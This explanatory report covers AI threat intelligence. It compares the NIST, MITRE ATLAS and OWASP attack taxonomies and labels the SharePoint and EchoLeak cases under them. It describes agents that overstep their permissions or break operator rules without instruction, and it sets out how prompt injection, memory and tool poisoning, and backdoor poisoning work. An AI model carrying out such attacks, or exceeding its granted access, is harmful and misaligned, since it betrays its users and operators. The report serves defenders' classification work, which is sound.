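# AI threat intelligence: why it is fragmented, and the case for shared attack taxonomies

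## What is threat intelligence, and how does AI change what it must describe?

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, collected and analysed to help others defend themselves. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes it from threat information. Under its definitions, threat information is anything that might help an organisation protect itself or notice an attacker, and it becomes intelligence when an analyst has combined, interpreted or enriched it enough to support a decision. Organisations exchange intelligence because attackers reuse whatever works. Sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase the guide credits to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security,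 a US non-profit.

Security teams developed threat intelligence around servers, networks and ordinary software. AI gives attackers new targets and tools, and AI systems can also do damage without an attacker. The organisations that track these events classify them differently, record few of them and share little of what they see. An attack in July 2025 that did not involve AI is a useful comparison, because the older arrangements worked reasonably well in that case.

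### One attack report, from discovery to use

On the evening of 18 July 2025, the security company Eye Security received an alert about a customer's server running SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Someone had placed a malicious file on the server, and the analysts at first suspected a stolen password, according to Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025). But the server's logs contained no successful login, and the suspicious request appeared to come from the page that users see after signing out. The attacker had got in without any credentials. The file, spinstall0.aspx, only revealed the server's cryptographic keys, which an attacker could use to get back in even after the owner had repaired the original flaw.

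Eye Security then scanned more than 23,000 SharePoint servers worldwide and eventually found more than 400 that attackers had broken into. It sent its evidence to national response teams and to the victims it could reach, and published its findings on 19 July.

Much of what it passed on was indicators of compromise, which are traces suggesting that someone has attacked a system. They included the network addresses the attacks came from, the name of the planted file, and the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. A defender can load these into monitoring tools within minutes, but they quickly go out of date. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) lists spinstall.aspx, spinstall1.aspx and spinstall2.aspx among the names attackers later used. Eye Security later added that the break-in did not require a file, since the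 attacker's code could run in the server's memory. Anyone who searched only for the original file name could have missed a compromised machine.

A defence based on an attacker's behaviour tends to stay useful for longer than one based on a particular file, because an attacker can rename a file in seconds but needs more work to find another way to steal passwords. Behaviour is described in terms of tactics, which are what the attacker wants at each stage of an attack, and techniques, which are how the attacker gets it. Microsoft described the SharePoint attacks this way. The attackers gained initial access by exploiting servers that faced the internet, and achieved persistence, or continued access, by leaving the malicious file and scheduled tasks behind. They then obtained credentials with Mimikatz, a tool that reads passwords from a computer's memory, and one group finished by encrypting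 its victims' files for ransom. These stage names match those of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods against ordinary computer systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE.

To identify which flaw to repair, defenders also use CVE numbers (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), each of which refers to a single flaw in a particular product. In the SharePoint response, the first alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerability (CVE-2025-53770)* (2025), named a new flaw. Two days later, CISA corrected itself in *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), reporting that the attackers were using two older flaws, CVE-2025-49706 and CVE-2025-49704. The correction mattered because Microsoft had released fixes for the older flaws on 8 July, and servers with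 those fixes should have been immune to the waves of attacks Eye Security had observed, as the company explained in its own correction.

A second scheme, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), groups flaws by kind. CISA's later technical analysis, *MAR-251132.c1.v1 Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities*, classified CVE-2025-49704 as code injection and CVE-2025-49706 as improper authentication. Eye Security described CVE-2025-49704 as a deserialization flaw, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. Both descriptions of CVE-2025-49704 can be reasonable, since the first concerns what the attacker achieves and the second concerns how. But two analysts counting flaws by kind would get different totals from the same event, even though the classification is mature and experts had examined the flaw closely.

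Defenders can pass all this between machines using STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format maintained by the standards body OASIS. OASIS (2021) published the current version as a standard. OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression* divides a STIX record into three kinds of object: facts about a network or computer, such as an address or a file; the analyst's concepts, such as an indicator, a campaign or a recommended response; and relationships that link the other two. A STIX record of the SharePoint case could link the hash of spinstall0.aspx to an indicator, and the indicator to a campaign. According to OASIS, defenders can then respond in seconds rather than hours or days, because software can act on the record before anyone reads it. STIX does not make its users agree on the categories they put into it.

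People still do much of the distribution, often through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where organisations in one sector exchange threat information. These organisations tend to run similar systems and face the same attackers. MS-ISAC, the centre for US state and local governments, warned its members on 19 July and sent them malicious addresses and file paths, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Expert SLTT Support in Face of the ToolShell Vulnerability*. The Center, which runs MS-ISAC, also found more than 1,100 servers at risk, its vice president Randy Rose said in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Server Hack Hit About 100 Organizations, Researchers Say* (2025).

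RH-ISAC, the retail and hospitality centre, also passed on Eye Security's list in *Microsoft Warns of Active Exploitation of SharePoint via ToolShell Zero-Day*. Two of the list's four network addresses came with the remark "we don't have context". Eye Security later linked one of them to what was probably a test run on 17 July, but RH-ISAC's page still gives the address alone and identifies the flaw under attack by the first, mistaken CVE number.

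Other defenders used the report almost at once. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer group, began looking for compromised servers the day Eye Security published and joined forces with the company the next day, according to its case file (DIVD, 2025). The volunteers ran their own scans and notified the owners of servers where they confirmed a break-in. In about two days, an alert at one customer had led to a worldwide search, with some errors along the way.

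### Three things called "AI threats"

The SharePoint case had an undisputed attacker, target and victim. The phrase "AI threat" covers at least three situations in which those roles differ.

An attack on AI targets an AI system, its data, its model or the tools it can use. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification from the British security company Sophos, gives the example of an AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent sends email through an outside tool, and an attacker who has taken over the tool makes the tool copy the messages to an address the attacker chose.

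In an attack using AI, the attacker prepares or carries out the attack with AI, and the target can be anything. LameHug, malware that struck Ukrainian government bodies in 2025, queried a hosted language model for the commands it would run on each infected computer. The commands varied between machines, so they were a poor basis for indicators. By October 2026, RH-ISAC was also sharing reports of such attacks, including one about a ransomware affiliate who had used the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to tools.

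An agent-caused incident is one in which an AI agent does harm without a human attacker directing it to. The closest examples in the sources that threat analysts draw on are older than today's language-model agents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a review from the telecoms company Orange, mentions an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian. Nobody had attacked the car or told it to do harm.

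Existing definitions and categories don't handle incidents without an attacker well. NIST's definition of a threat is broad enough to include some of them, since it covers any event that could do harm through, for example, the destruction of data. But Johnson and colleagues define tactics and techniques as the behaviour of an actor, and an actor as "an individual or a group posing a threat". If an agent deletes a company's records while trying to tidy them, an analyst can report the event but has no actor to name. Sophos has no category for such a case either, because it divides everything into malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI. Its heading "agent-initiated compromise" refers to an agent installing a software package that an attacker has already corrupted, which is still an attack on AI.

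Sophos argues that a headline that AI-related incidents "are up 300%" is meaningless if the total mixes a phishing email written by a chatbot with a coding agent that has let a corrupted package into a company's software. Suppose analysts record 100 incidents in one year: 80 attacks using AI, 15 attacks on AI and 5 agent-caused incidents. The next year they record 400, with 380 attacks using AI and no change in the other two counts. The total is up 300%, but a company worried about its own chatbot can't tell from that figure whether its risk has changed.

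A bulletin that warns of "rising AI threats" also leaves readers unsure where to start, because different threats need different remedies. Sophos treats malicious use of AI mainly as a problem of volume and speed, and existing detection tools may catch much of it. It treats attacks on AI more as a matter of trust and supply chains, where policy and secure design help more. An incident caused by an AI agent has no hostile address to block, and the obvious place to look is the agent's permissions.

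Attacks can be hard to categorize even with good definitions. If an attacker hijacks an AI-powered workflow to send malicious content to its users, Sophos classifies this as malicious use of AI, even though the attacker has attacked an AI system. It classifies fake installers for popular AI tools as malicious targeting of AI, even though the victim is a person looking for software and the attacker does not need to touch an AI system. Classifying by target would move both examples out of their current categories.

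### The main attacks on AI systems

Five kinds of attack on AI recur throughout the literature.

- Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it, as when stickers on a road sign mislead the image classifier in a self-driving car. The altered inputs go by the name of adversarial examples.
- Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data from which a model learns, or in the documents it later retrieves, so as to change its behaviour.
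- Model extraction means querying a model again and again until the answers suffice to build an approximate copy.
- Privacy attacks draw out information about the training data, either by recovering parts of it or by establishing whether a particular person's record was in it.
- Prompt injection means placing instructions in a language model's input, for instance in a web page that it will read, so that it acts against the wishes of its user or operator.

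Krawczyk and colleagues point out that conventional threat intelligence covers networks, servers and software, whereas intelligence about AI must also cover training data, model weights and the interfaces used to query a model. Attacks on AI also leave different traces. Every query in a model extraction attack can be ordinary, and Sophos notes that attacks on the model itself often look like normal activity until someone measures the pattern of queries over time. In prompt injection, the attacker can reword the instruction as easily as the SharePoint attackers renamed their file, so intelligence that records only the exact wording will go out of date at least as quickly as a record of the file name.

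Including an attack in a taxonomy does not show how often it happens outside the laboratory. Sophos included data poisoning in its scheme while acknowledging that it had no evidence of anyone using it in a real attack.

### Taxonomies, lists and databases

Several kinds of document are meant to organize this material, and people often treat them as interchangeable. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a company's AI assistant reads the page and emails a customer's file to the attacker.

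A taxonomy is a set of defined categories with rules for assigning cases to them. An analyst should be able to use it to decide whether an event counts as prompt injection, data theft or both. A top-ten list contains the risks its compilers consider most pressing, so it can't be relied on to classify every event. It may put prompt injection first and omit rarer attacks, and its entries may overlap. A knowledge base explains how attackers carry out each technique, with known examples and countermeasures. MITRE's ATLAS, the companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, is a knowledge base, but it also contains a taxonomy because it organizes its contents by tactic and technique.

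A vulnerability database would record the weakness in that particular assistant, and could do so before anyone had exploited it. An incident database would record the event: the date, the company that ran the assistant and the customer who was harmed. Neither type of database is limited to attacks. When Krawczyk and colleagues examined the AI Vulnerability Database, it had 40 public vulnerability entries and ten reports. One report describes a language model that judged the sentence "This film was filmed in" more or less favourably depending on the country that followed, a fault worth recording even though no attacker was involved. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near-harm that involves an AI system, so it would be badly wrong to treat the 1,366 distinct incidents it held in March 2026 as a count of attacks.

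### Three gaps

The experts who disagreed about the SharePoint case could at least refer to numbered flaws. For AI systems, Krawczyk and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for classifying weaknesses, and the existing schemes variously sort attackers' methods, flaws and harms.

Records of AI incidents are also incomplete. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for details such as the attacker's intent and the cause of the failure, but contributors fill them in inconsistently, and most reports contain only basic facts such as the title, the date and the parties involved. There are few documented cases of malicious model files.

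The remaining gap is in sharing. Eye Security could test 23,000 servers from the outside, and the Dutch volunteers could repeat the test, because the servers responded to anyone who requested the planted file. Nobody outside an AI company can scan its logs of prompts and answers, so other defenders usually depend on the company to report what it has seen.

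## What does each of the main AI attack frameworks classify?

The usual sources of names for attacks on AI systems are documents from NIST, MITRE and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers. In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), the network equipment maker Cisco proposes its own scheme and complains that each of these documents covers only "slices" of the field. One reason is that the publishers had different aims. NIST wanted researchers and engineers to use the same terms, MITRE wanted to catalogue attackers' behaviour for defenders, and OWASP wanted to show developers which risks to deal with first.

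### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's series belongs to adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks exploiting how models learn from data. It began with a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), which combined earlier surveys into a hierarchy of attacks, defences and consequences, and added a glossary. Four of the five authors worked for MITRE, which started its own catalogue a year later. NIST took comments on the draft until January 2020 but never issued a final version. In March 2023 it replaced the draft with a new one, numbered AI 100-2, which it published in final form in January 2024.

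The latest finished edition dates from March 2025. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by five properties:

- The type of system. Predictive AI sorts or forecasts, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content.
- The stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, such as training or deployment.
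- The attacker's goal, expressed as the property that the attacker wants to violate. This can be the system's availability, its integrity (whether it behaves correctly) or the privacy of its data. Generative AI has a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the restrictions that the system's owner has placed on it.
- The attacker's capabilities, such as control over some of the training data.
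- The attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals, and in a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

The entry for backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023, shows how these dimensions work together. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to a self-driving car's training data, labelled as speed limit signs. The finished model reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so it passes its tests, but anyone can make it misread a stop sign by putting the same kind of sticker on it. In NIST's terms, the system is predictive, the attack happens in training, the goal is to violate integrity, and the attacker controls some of the data and its labels.

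A change in the attacker's capabilities can move an attack to another entry. If the attacker can add photographs but somebody else labels them, the attack becomes a clean-label backdoor, NISTAML.021. The attacker then has to hide the manipulation in correctly labeled photographs. A company that checks labels might stop the original attack but miss this one, which is why researchers distinguish between them.

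Prompt injection also has two entries, direct and indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. In indirect injection, the attacker plants them in material that the model reads later, and never needs to use the system.

NIST added its numbers in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, as part of an index of attacks and mitigations. In a presentation on that edition, lead author Apostol Vassilev argued that precise references would help people adopt the taxonomy and help companies build products that check compliance with it.

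However, the index simplifies the five-part scheme. It divides attacks by type of system and then mostly by goal, so one attack can appear in several places. Prompt injection appears under all four goals for generative AI, always as NISTAML.018. Model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself, has three numbers: NISTAML.011 under availability, NISTAML.026 under integrity and NISTAML.051 under supply chain attacks, a heading that describes a way into the system rather than a goal.

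A report that gives only NISTAML.018 identifies the method, but not whether the attacker crashed a company's assistant or stole a file through it. An analyst entering the number in a database would have to record the goal separately, along with the life-cycle stage and the attacker's knowledge. In a June 2025 note on its web page for Vassilev and colleagues, NIST also acknowledged an error on the page where the index begins and left the correction to a later revision.

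The evidence for NIST's entries comes mainly from research. Vassilev and colleagues reviewed the literature, talked to experts and drew on their own work. In a presentation, Vassilev cited a July 2024 search of a preprint server that found more than 11,354 items on the subject since 2021. NIST describes the taxonomy as covering the "most widely studied and effective attacks", but researchers can study an attack heavily even if criminals rarely use it. The main text is about 60 pages long, and the subsections on evasion and poisoning "in the real world" are roughly a page each.

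NIST wrote the taxonomy for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, and following it is voluntary. It excludes failures that occur without an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design flaws can make a system inaccurate in normal use, but they leave these flaws out because the research field doesn't cover them. The taxonomy therefore doesn't include cases such as an agent deleting a company's records by mistake.

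### The 2026 draft, and "SI" in place of "AI"

The 2025 edition devotes less than a page to the security of agents. On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and how to mitigate them. It adds an index of attacks on agents alongside the general one, so readers should be able to cite an attack on an agent as precisely as backdoor poisoning. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026, so the entries could still change.

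The hierarchy looks much the same. The abstract still refers to types of machine learning, life-cycle stages, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. But it now refers to "SI systems", short for super intelligence, instead of the 2025 abstract's "AI systems".

NIST probably had to make this change. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Giella notes that superintelligence typically means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, but the agencies' documents apply the term to much less capable systems. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defined SI agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive information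 and act autonomously towards a goal. They typically consist of a generative model plus software that gives it tools. A customer service bot that can issue refunds would meet that definition.

So a reader who takes "SI" literally could assume that the new NIST draft is about machines that don't exist yet, when it applies to agents that companies already run. Someone searching for federal guidance on "AI agents" could also miss documents about "SI agents", and anyone linking the 2025 and 2026 editions has to treat the two terms as equivalent. But the draft's web page still lists "artificial intelligence" as its first keyword.

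The October document also has a category for events that the attack taxonomy leaves out. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security controls, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. This is close to an agent-caused incident, but a control incident need not harm anyone, and an agent could do harm while following all its operator's rules.

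### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, on ATT&CK. The data file behind the website, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics in release 2026.07, and the description of each one begins with "The adversary is". MITRE links 14 of them to tactics in ATT&CK, including initial access and persistence, two of the stages that Microsoft identified in the SharePoint attacks.

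The other two tactics are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers any access an attacker gains to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to ordinary use of a product that relies on it. AI Attack Staging covers preparation. An attacker might train a substitute for the target model, search for inputs that fool the substitute, and try only the best ones on the real system. MITRE notes that this preparation is difficult to mitigate because attackers can do some of it offline. The victim's logs may contain nothing unusual until the attacker tries those inputs on the real system.

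ATLAS shares 14 tactics with ATT&CK because attackers often reach an AI system through ordinary computers. The four newest ATLAS tactics, which MITRE added between 2023 and 2025, are all shared: privilege escalation, credential access, command and control, and lateral movement (moving from one system to another). In the entry for lateral movement, MITRE warns that attackers may target the places where a company stores or trains its models, and that agents can be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than a standard user account.

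Each tactic contains techniques, and some techniques have sub-techniques. A typical technique is MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080). The context is the material that an agent's language model takes into account when it answers or acts. An attacker who manipulates it can persistently change the agent's behaviour. The technique has two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread. In Memory, the attacker gets the model to store an instruction or preference for later. In Thread, the instruction stays in a conversation's earlier messages, which the model continues to use.

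An attacker could send a document to an agent that pays a company's bills, causing it to remember that one supplier's invoices never need approval. Three weeks later, the attacker could send a fake invoice in that supplier's name with nothing suspicious in it. A security team that examined only the payment would miss the cause, but knowing about AML.T0080 would give the team a reason to inspect the agent's memory. Unlike NIST's scheme, the entry doesn't depend on how much the attacker knew about the model, a detail that would probably not help the team much at that point.

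D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, matches defences to attacks through the things that both affect, such as files or accounts. It includes AI Agent Context Poisoning, but MITRE hasn't yet linked the technique to anything it affects, so D3FEND can't match it to any defences.

The evidence for an attack technique is easier to judge in ATLAS than in the NIST taxonomy, because MITRE gives each technique a maturity level. MITRE added the levels in version 5.0.0, released in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in a research setting, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a security exercise or a test on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. A company short of time can filter the catalogue and start with the realized techniques.

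The filter requires some care because a technique can have a higher level than its sub-techniques. MITRE rates Acquire Public AI Artifacts as realized, but rates the sub-technique of acquiring datasets as only demonstrated. A low level can also reflect how hard a behaviour is to observe. MITRE rates searching journals and conference proceedings for information about a target's AI as only feasible. Attackers can surely read journals, but doing so leaves little evidence.

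ATLAS also contains case studies, each of which breaks an event into steps and assigns a technique to each step. MITRE includes both incidents and exercises. In one incident, in 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post abuse, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. In one exercise, in 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber got malware past a detector made by Cylance by adding text from a video game to the malicious files. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* calls all the case studies "real-world". The Tay and Cylance cases both involved real products, but only the Tay case had real attackers, so the number of case studies is not a count of known attacks.

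The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. According to MITRE, version 5.0.0 had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. Vectra AI reports 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies by November 2025. For the May 2026 release, CyberDefenders' glossary page *MITRE ATLAS* gives about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. The training company EC-Council also counts 57 case studies, along with 35 mitigations, but it gives 170 techniques, probably because it includes sub-techniques. A security product that "covers 90 ATLAS techniques" could therefore cover most of the catalogue or about half of it, depending on which total the seller uses.

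Much of the growth is in attacks on agents. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, worked with MITRE on 14 techniques and sub-techniques added to ATLAS in autumn 2025, including context poisoning. A later entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110), covers tampering with a tool the agent already uses, for instance by changing its description or adding hidden instructions to its code. The email tool in Sophos's example, which an attacker had altered to copy messages to another address, would fit here.

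MITRE now publishes a new release of ATLAS every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), and has made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. The article describes a project with 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, which helped to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also mentions a first "rapid response report", part of a faster process for analysing major incidents as they occur. NIST's slower cycle of drafts and public comments would be a poor fit for this work, but a NIST reference stays unchanged for a year or more. Because ATLAS changes monthly, a citation should give the release as well as the technique.

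Besides covering AI in ATLAS, MITRE added techniques that involve AI to version 20 of its ATT&CK catalogue, as described in its *Updates* (2026).

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its Top 10 of web application security risks, first published in 2003. Its two AI lists also classify risks, in rough order of importance. The *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, released in November 2024, covers applications built on language models and revises a list from August 2023. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, released in December 2025, covers agents.

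| Position | Language-model applications (2025 edition) | Agents (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Supply chain | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Excessive agency | Memory and context poisoning |
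| 7 | System prompt leakage | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Misinformation | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Rogue agents |

The OWASP list includes both attacks and design mistakes. Improper output handling, for example, means that an application passes a model's output to other software without checking it first. If the output contains a database command, the database may run it. OWASP wrote the list for developers, who are best placed to prevent this by adding the check.

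The entry on excessive agency, LLM06:2025, concerns applications that give a language model more power to act than it needs. OWASP identifies three causes: the model has access to functions it doesn't need, has broader permissions than it needs, or can take important actions without anyone's approval. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer connects an assistant that summarises incoming email to a mail tool that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

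Each cause has its own remedy. The developer could choose a tool that only reads mail, give the assistant a login with read-only permission, or make the user press "send" on every message. None of these requires the developer to recognise a malicious email, so they would help even if the attacker found a new way to hide the instructions. They would also help if there were no attacker. OWASP's definition applies whatever caused the model to go wrong, so excessive agency can also describe an agent that emails the wrong customer by mistake.

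Other entries also cover events without an attacker. Misinformation includes false statements that a model produces by itself. In the list for agents, cascading failures are faults that spread from one agent to others, and the original fault can be either a hallucination or a poisoned memory. Such entries make the lists broader in this respect than NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS, although a list of ten entries can't describe attacks in nearly as much detail.

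OWASP relies on its contributors' judgement to decide what goes on its language-model list. For the first version, they wrote up 43 possible threats and reduced them to ten in several rounds of voting. The web list is based on stronger evidence. For its 2021 edition, OWASP chose eight of the ten categories using data from companies that test applications, and took the other two from a survey of practitioners. It had no comparable test results for language-model applications in 2023, when most of them were only months old. Expert opinion was a sensible substitute, and the entries refer to known cases, but prompt injection's first place does not measure how often it happens or how much damage it does.

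An entry's number is its position in the list, so the same number can mean different things in different editions. LLM02 was insecure output handling in 2023 and is sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition, so OWASP attaches the year to the number. Model theft was tenth in 2023 but has no entry of its own in the 2025 edition, which covers copying a model through repeated queries under unbounded consumption. A company that filed its incidents by OWASP number would need to reclassify them after each revision. Otherwise, it might record a fall in model theft only because the list had changed.

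The list for agents exists because an agent, unlike a simple chatbot, plans over many steps, uses other software under its own or a user's identity, and may take instructions from other agents. One entry, identity and privilege abuse, includes cases where a low-privileged agent gets a more privileged one to act for it. Developers whose product only answers questions can mostly ignore the agent list, but those building an agent need both lists because an agent still contains a language model.

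The following table compares the three schemes. The row on attackers matters most for incident records because it shows whether a scheme can categorize an event with no attacker.

| | NIST taxonomy (2025 edition) | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Common terms for research and standards | A catalogue of attackers' behaviour | Advice on what to fix first |
| What one entry describes | A type of attack, grouped mainly by the attacker's goal | A technique, grouped by the attacker's tactic | A risk in an application or agent |
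| Example | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Excessive agency (LLM06:2025) |
| Main users | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Security teams | Developers and those who review their work |
| Evidence for an entry | Published research and expert advice | Research, exercises or real incidents, with a maturity level | Contributors' judgement, with known cases as examples |
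| Does it require an attacker? | Yes | Yes | No, for some entries |
| Updates | New editions, after public comment on some drafts | Monthly releases, with outside contributions | Occasional new editions |
| What the number means | An attack, though some attacks have several numbers | A technique or sub-technique | A position in one edition of the list |

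## Do the frameworks put the same attack in the same place?

NIST, MITRE and OWASP classify different things, so their labels for the same attack need not match. This would do little harm if analysts could translate between the labels, and if two analysts using the same framework usually chose the same one. But translation often loses information. There is little evidence on whether analysts agree when they label AI attacks, and the evidence from ordinary security is discouraging.

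### EchoLeak under four schemes

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The company reported the flaw to Microsoft and published the details in June, after Microsoft had dealt with it, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The flaw became known as EchoLeak.

Copilot answers questions using emails and files its user can open. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot read that email while answering a later question from the employee, it could follow the instructions and pass confidential data to the attacker. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, points out that the attacker needed no access to Copilot or anything else inside the company. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and Fortune (2025) described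 the flaw as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

These facts are not in much dispute, but the flaw has several names. Aim called it an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that an attacker gets a language model to leak information from outside its intended context. The case study's title calls it a zero-click prompt injection. The official CVE record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", after the flaw's effect, but its description begins with the cause, "Ai command injection". An analyst could therefore group EchoLeak with data leaks or with injection attacks, depending on whether they sorted flaws by title or description.

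The record's CWE class, which identifies the type of flaw, has also varied. Copies last updated in August 2025, including INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), give CWE-77, command injection. Later copies from GCVE (2025) and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* give CWE-74, the broader injection class that includes CWE-77. Neither class is specific to language models. As with the SharePoint flaws, an analyst counting flaws by type would get different totals depending on which record they used.

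Even EchoLeak's severity depends on who assessed it. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both agreed that the attack worked over a network, required no account or user action, and could expose a lot of confidential data. Only Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data.

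The CWE class in the following table comes from the record. The NIST, ATLAS and OWASP labels are the closest matches among those frameworks' categories, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) sets many of these categories side by side.

| Scheme | Likely label for EchoLeak | What a reader learns from it | What a reader doesn't learn |
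|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | The instructions were in material that the model read, so the attacker didn't need to use Copilot | That the attacker was after data |
| ATLAS | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | What the attacker did and what came out | Which weakness in the product to repair |
| OWASP | Prompt injection (LLM01:2025) | Which risk the developer should reduce | Whether the instructions came from the user or from an outsider's email |
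| CWE | Injection (CWE-74), earlier command injection (CWE-77) | The product let untrusted input act as instructions | That a language model was involved, or that data leaked |

An analyst can recover some of the missing facts by adding labels. NIST has entries for leaking information from user interactions (NISTAML.036) and for compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039), and either could describe the theft of data through Copilot. OWASP's entry for sensitive information disclosure could also apply, and arguably so could improper output handling, since the data left through Copilot's answer. If Copilot counts as an agent, as Fortune assumed, agent goal hijack from OWASP's other list fits as well. Each added label makes the record more complete, but also makes it more likely that two analysts will label the same attack differently.

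None of the labels in the table records that the attack worked without a click. Many companies train staff not to open suspicious links, and that training would not have helped here.

Other publishers have chosen labels that are harder to justify. Servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* files the case under the ATT&CK technique Exploit Public-Facing Application. That label suits the SharePoint attacks but fits EchoLeak less well, because an outsider could reach Copilot only through an employee's mail.

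The security vendor Aviatrix lists several techniques, including User Execution: Malicious Link, which is for attacks in which the victim clicks on a link. It also lists the ATLAS technique for planting something in an agent's memory, although the attack in the case study works through an email that Copilot reads and needs no stored memory. Aviatrix describes EchoLeak as "exploited in the wild", whereas CISA's assessment in the CVE record, dated 14 June 2025, is "Exploitation: none". A company that relied on Aviatrix's page could conclude that criminals were already using EchoLeak and that staff training would stop them. Two pages are too few to show how common such errors are, but even this famous, well-documented case was given incompatible labels.

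### How well the catalogues match

Kiribuchi and colleagues, who work for the Japan AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, compared the frameworks more systematically. They sorted attacks on AI into eleven types by technical method and looked for each type in NIST's 2025 taxonomy and in ATLAS. One type, gathering information about training data, has six subtypes, so they had 16 kinds of attack to look for.

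They found no equivalent in ATLAS for five of the 16:

- Attribute inference, or working out an undisclosed fact about a person in the training data.
- Property inference, or working out a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women in it.
- Prompt stealing, or working out the prompt behind a model's output.
- Adversarial fine-tuning, or training a finished model further to make it behave badly.
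- Rowhammer, a hardware attack in which intensive use of some memory cells changes the contents of their neighbours.

NIST's taxonomy lacked two: adversarial fine-tuning again, and code injection, such as hiding a malicious program in a model file.

ATLAS's gaps could reflect its focus on practical attacks, since several of these five are mainly research topics. But MITRE also accepts techniques that have worked only in research, so a lack of real incidents isn't a complete explanation. Some of the gaps may have closed, because MITRE has added many techniques to ATLAS since Kiribuchi and colleagues' comparison.

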